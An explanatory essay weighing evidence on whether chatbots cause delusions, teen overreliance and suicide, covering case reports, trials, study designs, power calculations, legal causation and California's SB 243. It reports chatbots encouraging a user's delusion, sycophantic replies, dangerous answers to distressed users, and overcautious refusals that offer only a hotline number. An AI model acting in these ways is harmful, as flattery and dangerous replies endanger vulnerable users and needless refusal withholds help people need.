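Doctors have begun to describe patients whose delusions developed during long conversations with chatbots. Pierre and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, reported on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

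Her delusions went away in hospital, with antipsychotic medication, and returned three months later. Doctors have good evidence that a drug caused a rash if the rash clears when the patient stops the drug and comes back when they resume it. This woman's relapse is harder to interpret because by then she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, as well as continuing her long chatbot sessions. Based on the logs, it is reasonable to think that the chatbot shaped what she believed, but it is not possible to tell whether she would have become psychotic without it.

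Another case involved information rather than encouragement. Eichenberger and colleagues (2025) described a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, then became paranoid and began hallucinating. Bromide is known to cause psychosis, but the doctors did not have his conversation and could not confirm what ChatGPT had told him. A misleading web page might have had the same result, so the harm was not necessarily specific to chatbots.

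Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often because it seemed to reinforce delusions. That is about 7 in 10,000 patients, but it cannot be treated as a rate of harm because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and probably missed some cases. A note that a patient talked to ChatGPT while ill also does not show that the chatbot made the illness worse. Patients with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television.

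These reports establish that chatbots can become part of a delusion and that clinicians take the problem seriously. They have no comparison group, so they cannot show that chatbots make psychosis more common.

### Teenagers' own accounts

Some teenagers say they cannot stop using AI companions. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues analysed 318 posts by self-reported 13- to 17-year-olds on a Reddit forum about Character.AI (*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, 2026). Many had started using Character.AI for emotional support or to make up stories. They later described losing sleep, doing worse at school and drifting away from friends and family.

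The researchers found all six signs of behavioural addiction in the posts: an activity dominates someone's life, they use it to manage their mood, they need more and more of it, they feel distress without it, it causes conflict, and they relapse after quitting. But they had collected the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", and then looked specifically for those six signs. The study therefore describes what overreliance is like for teenagers who complain of it, but cannot show how common it is.

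The posts are still useful for judging whether the alarm is a media panic. The collection begins in January 2023, nearly two years before Megan Garcia sued, so publicity about her son's death cannot explain the earliest complaints. The posts also suggest that overreliance can end, since teenagers wrote that they had cut back after noticing the damage, after their lives offline improved, or after changes to the app frustrated them. But "quit" was another of the search terms, so the collection probably overrepresents teenagers who managed to quit.

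### Evidence that chatbots help

A chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using an ordinary AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This result need not conflict with the UBC trial. The experiment measured loneliness before and after a short session, while the UBC trial measured it after two weeks, when the comfort of each chat may have worn off.

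Chatbots designed for treatment have produced stronger results. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues gave a chatbot called Therabot to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put 104 similar adults on a waiting list. After four weeks, users' symptoms of depression had fallen by about half, and the standardized effect compared with the waiting group was more than 0.8. This effect is far larger than any harm found in the trials of everyday use, but it is probably too high, because people given a new treatment expect to improve and people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The result cannot be applied to Character.AI or ordinary ChatGPT, because the developers trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations and staff monitored its messages. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, also describes the evidence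 on therapy chatbots as stronger but limited to such products.

The same review of attachment to AI companions describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion app had better emotional and general well-being than students without it. Because the comparison group had no app at all, the study cannot show whether the benefit came from the conversations or from taking part in a wellness programme.

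The claim most relevant to the lawsuits is that companion chatbots have prevented suicides. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. About 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in earlier research on American students, so Replika was reaching people who might need help.

These thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they are weak evidence of cause. The students could not know how they would have felt without Replika, and the study had no comparison group. It also left out anyone who had found the app harmful and quit within a month, and anyone who had died. The findings are partly out of date because the survey took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when Replika combined an early language model with replies that people had written in advance.

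The three surviving users in the OpenAI suits face the same difficulty, but their saved conversations, if they have any, could show what ChatGPT wrote and when their beliefs changed. Maples and colleagues had only the students' recollections. Without better records, it is inconsistent to dismiss one set of testimony as anecdote and accept the other.

### The people and outcomes that research has missed

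No randomised trial has measured whether AI companions lead minors to harm themselves, go to hospital or die. Research on teenagers relies mostly on surveys, forum posts and reactions to sample conversations. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups but have not measured how much harm chatbots cause across a population. Researchers have barely begun to measure how chatbots affect suicide among children.

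Several other groups are missing from the studies. The trials of everyday use did not focus on people who were already suicidal or psychotic, although many of the lawsuits concern such people. More funding would not close all of these gaps, because researchers could not ethically ask a suicidal 14-year-old to spend months with an unsafe companion chatbot. The heaviest users tend to drop out of studies of existing users, and surveys cannot reach people who have died. Most of the American studies recruited English-speaking adults through websites that pay people to take part in research. Children under 13 are almost entirely absent, though many of them use AI.

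Adolescents' use of Character.AI has also become harder to observe. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, the company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Studies of how months of such chats affected teenagers will have to rely largely on saved logs, medical records and the memories of people who have since stopped.

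## What evidence would show a distinctive causal role

Both sides can usually interpret a chatbot study as support for their view once it is published, so Freethink proposes deciding in advance what would convince us that AI is or is not a problem for young people. Its criteria are hypotheses that a study could prove wrong, decent sample sizes, clinically validated measures and effects that are not trivial.

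The last condition needs care because an effect that is trivial on a loneliness scale can matter a great deal when the outcome is death, as with the 5% increase in the earlier ChatGPT example. Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect on each outcome would matter. A negative result counts against harm only if it is precise enough to rule out an effect of that size.

No study of users can prove a moral panic by itself, because panic also depends on how alarmed people are. In the table below, a result points to panic if it rules out harm on the scale critics fear.

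| Design | Result pointing to real harm | Result pointing to panic | Main way to misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company restricts or withdraws a chatbot | Self-harm falls among its users but not among similar people who kept access | No fall, in a study large enough to detect one | Users grieve, or switch to another chatbot |
| Service outages | Fewer crises than at the same hours in other weeks | As many crises, or more | An outage is too short to undo months of use |
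| Dose-response | Harm rises with use that users did not choose | Harm rises only with use that they chose | Troubled people use chatbots more |
| Case-crossover | Dangerous replies are more common just before a crisis than on the same person's other bad days | They are equally common | A worsening illness changes what the user writes |
| Random change to one feature | People given the safer version harm themselves less | No difference, in a large and long trial | A short trial measures only mood |
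| Full chat logs | Intentions or plans change after a reply | The plan came first and the replies did not alter it | Someone has picked the messages |

The first two designs also test whether a harm is distinctive. People who lose access to a chatbot still have songs, games, diaries and search engines, so any change in their health reflects what the chatbot added beyond those. The test works only if they do not switch to another chatbot.

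### Changes that users did not choose

Character.AI's restriction on minors looks like a natural experiment. The company announced in October 2025 that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Because 18-year-olds kept their access, researchers could compare the change in self-harm among 17-year-olds with the change among 18-year-olds, a method called difference-in-differences. If hospital visits for self-harm fell by 6% among 17-year-olds and 4% among 18-year-olds, only the extra 2 percentage points could be due to the ban.

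No published study appears to have made this comparison, and it would be difficult to make. The company cut young users' daily hours before the deadline, as KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports, so the change has no single date. Some minors still get in by giving a false age, according to anecdotal reports in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Evasion was widespread after Australia banned younger teenagers from social media. Only about 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds covered by the ban complied, according to a survey described by the Becker Friedman Institute.

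Suppose that 10% of 17-year-olds used Character.AI, that using it raised their risk of self-harm by half, and that the ban made half of them stop using it. Self-harm across the whole age group would fall by only about 2%, which is no bigger than an ordinary year-to-year change. Researchers would learn much more from a list of the accounts that lost access.

They should also not expect an early answer. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) found no sign that school phone bans, which 21 American states enforced in the fall of 2025, had improved students' mental health. But Saffer calls the results preliminary because so little time had passed.

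OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. It brought the model back for paying users later that year, then ended programmers' access to it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Many users were distraught at losing the model. "I am in full grief mode today," wrote one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the August replacement as a natural experiment, but it covers users' reactions in the first 48 hours, not what happened to their health.

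If crises increased in the weeks after a chatbot was withdrawn, the chatbot might have been protecting people, or it might have made them dependent, much as someone who suddenly stops taking a sedative can feel dreadful even if the drug was doing them no good. KQED reports that a bioethicist at Berkeley warned of self-harm among young people cut off from Character.AI. Predictions made before a withdrawal should therefore cover what happens after the first weeks too. If crises rose and then fell below their original level, that would suggest the chatbot had been harmful, while a lasting rise would suggest it had helped. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so it could compare them with other users, though people who pay for a chatbot may be more attached to it.

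Outages are brief, so grief matters less. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a public register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers between January 2025 and October 2026 to study automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already running continued as usual. Outages evidently interrupt what people do with AI, but nobody seems to have checked whether hospital visits or calls to crisis lines change when they happen.

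Suicides are too rare for outages to show clearly whether ChatGPT causes them. At the earlier estimate of about 210 suicides a week among ChatGPT's American users, about 10 would normally occur in the span of an eight-hour outage. If ChatGPT caused 5% of them and an outage prevented those deaths immediately, 100 such outages would reduce the expected total from 1,000 to 950. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32 through chance alone, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

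Researchers can also remove access to AI experimentally. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, which made it difficult to switch to another assistant. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person, but their emotional state did not change. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

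This is fairly good evidence of displacement. The result is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, but asking a chatbot a practical question can also replace a conversation with a person. However, participants knew which group they were in, and about 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If those who left the one-day group were people whose loneliness was easing, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. The trial also did not measure self-harm or anything close to it.

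Studies that track changes from when someone starts using a chatbot provide weaker causal evidence, because people choose when to start. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied difference-in-differences to social media posts, after checking that companion users and comparison groups had followed similar trends beforehand. That check is necessary, but it does not remove self-selection.

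### Dose, timing and single features

If chatbots do harm, more exposure should usually mean more harm, which is one of the Bradford Hill considerations. But researchers have to decide how to measure exposure. In the deactivation trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, while the number of minutes they normally spent on it each day made no difference. The relevant measure may be how many months someone has spent getting used to asking a machine, or how many dangerous replies they have received.

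Harm need not rise steadily with the dose. When Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, attachment was greatest at a moderate setting and lower at very strong ones. A study that compared only the weakest and strongest settings would have underestimated the effect. Researchers should therefore predict the shape of the dose-response curve beforehand, or any curve they find will seem to confirm the theory.

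A case-crossover study looks at when harm occurs within one person's life. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* compared the day each person died with the same weekday in the other weeks of that month. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness are the same on all those days, so they cannot explain a difference between the days.

One study design would compare a person's chatbot conversations just before a suicide attempt with the same person's conversations on other days. Hours of use would be a poor measure, because someone in a worsening crisis may open the app more often. Comparing the chatbot's replies to equally desperate messages would be more informative, because replies vary and two people in much the same state may get different ones. If those who happened to get a dangerous reply were more likely to harm themselves that night, their earlier condition would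 not easily explain the difference. Such a study would need an enormous number of conversations linked to medical records.

Smaller studies could follow people at high risk with their consent. *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk* describes one in which participants answered six short surveys a day for 28 days, while software captured their phone screens every five seconds. The same method could record chatbot conversations along with the user's mood before and after. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), who all work for Crisis Text Line, a provider of human counselling by text, propose a similar study of adolescents leaving hospital, using dated chatbot transcripts. They found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to measure the effect on suicide risk.

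A trial that changes one feature of a chatbot can show whether that feature matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Three groups discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group used none. At the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

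Flattery therefore seems to have its own effect, since the chatbots shared instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. This effect would also be distinctive, because a song cannot agree with a listener's account of a quarrel. However, the effect is small, and being a little less satisfied with one's friends is much less serious than a suicidal crisis.

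Memory has shown less effect so far. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people received relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another used answers from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People's views of all three versions changed over the week, mostly because of repeated use. Five conversations give a chatbot little to remember, so the trial does not rule out an effect after a year.

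A company could ethically test a new safeguard by giving it to a random half of its users first and to everyone else a few months later, since nobody would get a worse product than the one already on sale. If the safeguard reduced hospital visits, the older version must have been contributing to some of them or failing to prevent them.

### How many people a study needs

To detect a rare harm, researchers need enough cases that the difference between groups is larger than chance would likely produce. Suppose two groups of equal size are alike except that one uses a chatbot. If D non-users die, about RR × D users will die, where RR is the relative risk. The difference is about (RR − 1)D, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about √((1 + RR)D).

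Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. Together these require the difference to be about 2.8 standard deviations. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and solving for D gives

D ≈ 7.84(1 + RR) / (RR − 1)²

A person-year is one person followed for one year. At 10 deaths per 100,000 person-years, the formula gives these figures.

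| Relative risk | Deaths needed in the unexposed group | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 240,000 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 780,000 |
| 1.2 | 431 | 4.3 million |
| 1.05 | 6,429 | 64 million |

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants, or about 156 person-years of observation. Detecting a relative risk of 1.5 for death would take about 10,000 trials of that size. The study in the last row is impractical because it would need roughly all of ChatGPT's American users and as many similar people who do not use it.

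Hospital visits for self-harm are easier to study. If 200 people in 100,000 go to hospital after harming themselves each year, as in the Lantern example, detecting a relative risk of 1.5 requires about 39,000 person-years in each group. A large health insurer could provide that much data if it knew which of its members used chatbots. Researchers would need far fewer people if they compared the earlier chatbot use of patients who have harmed themselves with that of similar patients who have not.

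Given these figures, a study of 100,000 people could easily find no extra deaths even if the risk had doubled, so such a result is not good evidence of a moral panic.

### From a group to one person

Even a perfect study of a million users could not establish why one of them died. Some courts estimate the chance that an exposure caused a particular person's injury using the probability of causation, (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, as in the Lantern example. The probability is 33% for a relative risk of 1.5, 50% for 2 and 67% for 3.

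The civil standard of more likely than not makes a relative risk of 2 a natural dividing line. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a suit over a nerve disorder that some people developed after a swine flu vaccination, a federal court held that a relative risk above 2 met the plaintiff's burden of proof, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. Not every court accepts this reasoning. Like suicide, some diseases have many causes, and *Epidemiological evidence in law* discusses a decision by South Korea's Supreme Court that for such diseases, a correlation in the population does not by itself establish what made one person ill.

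The threshold can also produce odd results. Suppose a chatbot raises the risk of suicide by half and 300 of its users die. About 100 of them would have lived without it, yet none of the 300 families could win a lawsuit on the statistics alone.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland raises a more basic objection, that relative risk does not measure how many cases an exposure caused. It reflects the extra deaths during a study but misses people who would have died during the study anyway and died sooner because of the exposure. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* demonstrates this with four people. A and B are exposed to something, and each has an identical twin who is not. Suppose A dies in the first year and A's twin in the third, while B and B's twin both survive the five-year study. One of the two people in each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the calculated probability of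 causation is zero, even though the exposure caused A to die two years early.

If the study is otherwise sound, the formula therefore gives a minimum probability of causation. A relative risk above 2 shows that the exposure probably caused a typical case, but a relative risk below 2 does not rule this out. This matters for suicide because a chatbot might lead someone to die in March who would otherwise have died in December. The trial judge in *Carter* treated the possibility of a later attempt as irrelevant for the same reason.

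Schachtman Law replies that the burden of proof stays with the person making the claim, and that researchers can study the relevant subgroup, where relative risk applies again. This works if some people are more vulnerable, since the relative risk might be 1.1 for all teenagers and 3 for those with severe depression. But it doesn't solve the problem of timing, because deaths that came early would be just as undetectable within the subgroup.

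A stricter approach would require population evidence before considering any individual case, as *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* recommends for workers' illnesses. This makes sense for cancer, because nobody can watch a chemical cause a tumour. But words can leave a record of their effect. Without any study of how text messages affect young men in general, a Massachusetts court found that Michelle Carter had caused a death.

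The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. If the relative risk is 1.5, the odds that the chatbot caused a given user's death are at least 1 to 2. Suppose a chat log like the user's is four times as likely if the chatbot caused the death as if it did not. The odds then become at least 4 to 2, or a probability of about 67%. Lawyers would dispute the figure of four, but a modest population effect and a revealing log could together meet a standard that neither meets alone.

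### What chat logs add, and what they leave out

In the lyrics cases, the words on the record were known, but not how the listener had understood them. A full chat log also includes the user's messages, and every message is timestamped. Suppose a woman writes at nine in the evening that she will see her doctor in the morning. The chatbot answers that doctors have never understood her, and ten minutes later she writes that she has decided not to go. The log shows her plan, the reply and the change of plan, in that order. If she had instead written at eight that she had already cancelled, the reply could not have been the reason.

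Readers who know that someone died may read warning signs into the whole chat log. To guard against this, experts could read only the user's messages, with the chatbot's replies and the outcome hidden, and mark where the person seemed to become more or less determined to act. A second group could separately mark which replies were dangerous or helpful. If determination tended to rise after dangerous replies and fall after helpful ones, hindsight would be a much less likely explanation for the apparent link. Researchers would also need logs from equally distressed users who came to no harm, to tell whether a dangerous reply was unusual.

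With the original model and settings, investigators could also run the same conversation 1,000 times to learn how often the model produces the dangerous reply. The results would help show whether the design was defective more than what caused the death. Outsiders can't run this test once a company retires the model, so preserving old versions matters as much as preserving the messages.

A chat log leaves out most of a person's life, such as an argument at dinner, a missed dose of medication or a friend who did not call back. It may not show whether a message was sincere, since, as Freethink points out, many people act out emotional crises in role-play. It also cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

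Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her conversations with ChatGPT cannot show whether, without it, she would have confided in one of those people or in no one.

Genuine quotations can still mislead. A user who exchanges 50 messages a day for 200 days leaves 10,000 messages, and each side can pick the ten that best support its case. Most of what the public sees has been selected in this way, including the chatbot's most quoted line in the Setzer case and OpenAI's count of referrals in the Raine case. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews 71 news articles about 36 alleged cases and cautions that such reports come largely from journalism, not from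 verified clinical data. Each side should have to produce the conversation surrounding any message it quotes, and any count should come with the total it was drawn from.

### Who holds the data

Most of the stronger study designs need two kinds of data that outside researchers usually don't have. Chatbot companies hold the conversations, the dates of every model change and the list of accounts each change affected. Hospitals and death registries hold the records of outcomes.

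Zuromski and colleagues note, for example, that chatbots often suggest a crisis line, but only the companies know how many young users follow the link. In one set of interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none reported using a crisis line the chatbot had recommended, and some had found the suggestion distressing. A count of referrals may therefore be a poor measure of how many people got help.

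Users' own reports are a poor substitute for chat records. Two weeks after the deactivation trial, people who had given up AI for longer reported using it much less than the comparison group did. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in use between the two groups. Users can download and donate their conversations, as Zuromski and colleagues suggest, but volunteers may differ from other users, and people who have died cannot volunteer.

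An independent body could match chatbot accounts with health records on secure computers and let approved researchers see only the combined results. This would seriously risk people's privacy, since few documents are more intimate than these conversations, and some people might stop confiding in chatbots if they knew about the matching. Researchers should publish their predictions before they get access. Companies should not be able to block publication, because choosing which studies appear could let them make a harmful product look safe.

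### Acting before the results arrive

California passed SB 243 in 2025 without waiting for such studies. As passed, the law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to a crisis service, and to remind users they know to be minors to take regular breaks. Freethink objects that the law rests on two studies that had not been peer reviewed. Zuromski and colleagues also think regulation is running ahead of the evidence, but they consider offering crisis resources a bare minimum.

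The objection is not decisive against a law, because a law does not need the same proof as a lawsuit. The federal judge Jack Weinstein, quoted by Schachtman Law, distinguished agencies, which may regulate on a low probability of causation, from courts, which need more than 50%. A court makes a particular company pay for a particular death, whereas a regulator tries to reduce future harm and so has to weigh the chance of restricting something harmless against the chance of leaving something harmful unregulated.

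Suppose a restriction would save 40 lives a year if chatbots are as dangerous as critics fear, but would cause 10 deaths a year if they mostly help people. It would save lives on average if the chance that the critics are right is above 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. A much smaller chance would be enough to justify a break reminder, which probably does almost no harm. A ban on all emotional conversation would need stronger evidence, because everyone who benefits from those conversations would lose them.

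Those benefits are the main reason for caution. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* cites a survey in which more than 90% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health support called them helpful. It would be rash to assume that none of them were safer as a result, although feeling helped doesn't prove that they were. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that the threat of lawsuits could backfire. A company might respond by having its chatbot give a phone number and refuse to say more. This may already be happening. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice, possibly because chatbots had become too cautious.

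Waiting for evidence can also do harm. If chatbots are causing deaths, more people will die while researchers collect data. Companies may delete or sell records that could have shown whether chatbots were the cause. A company that makes its product safer may also lose users to one that does not. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 55% of people who tried three unlabelled chatbots preferred to continue with the sycophantic one.

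SB 243 is easier to defend than a ban because its main requirements are cheap and a legislature can reverse them. It could also have produced better evidence. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, but a referral count does not show whether anyone got help. Legislators could instead require companies to introduce each safeguard for a random group of users first, keep the records, and let independent researchers compare hospital visits between the groups. They could also set a review date, when the legislature would have to examine the results and strengthen, change or repeal the rule.
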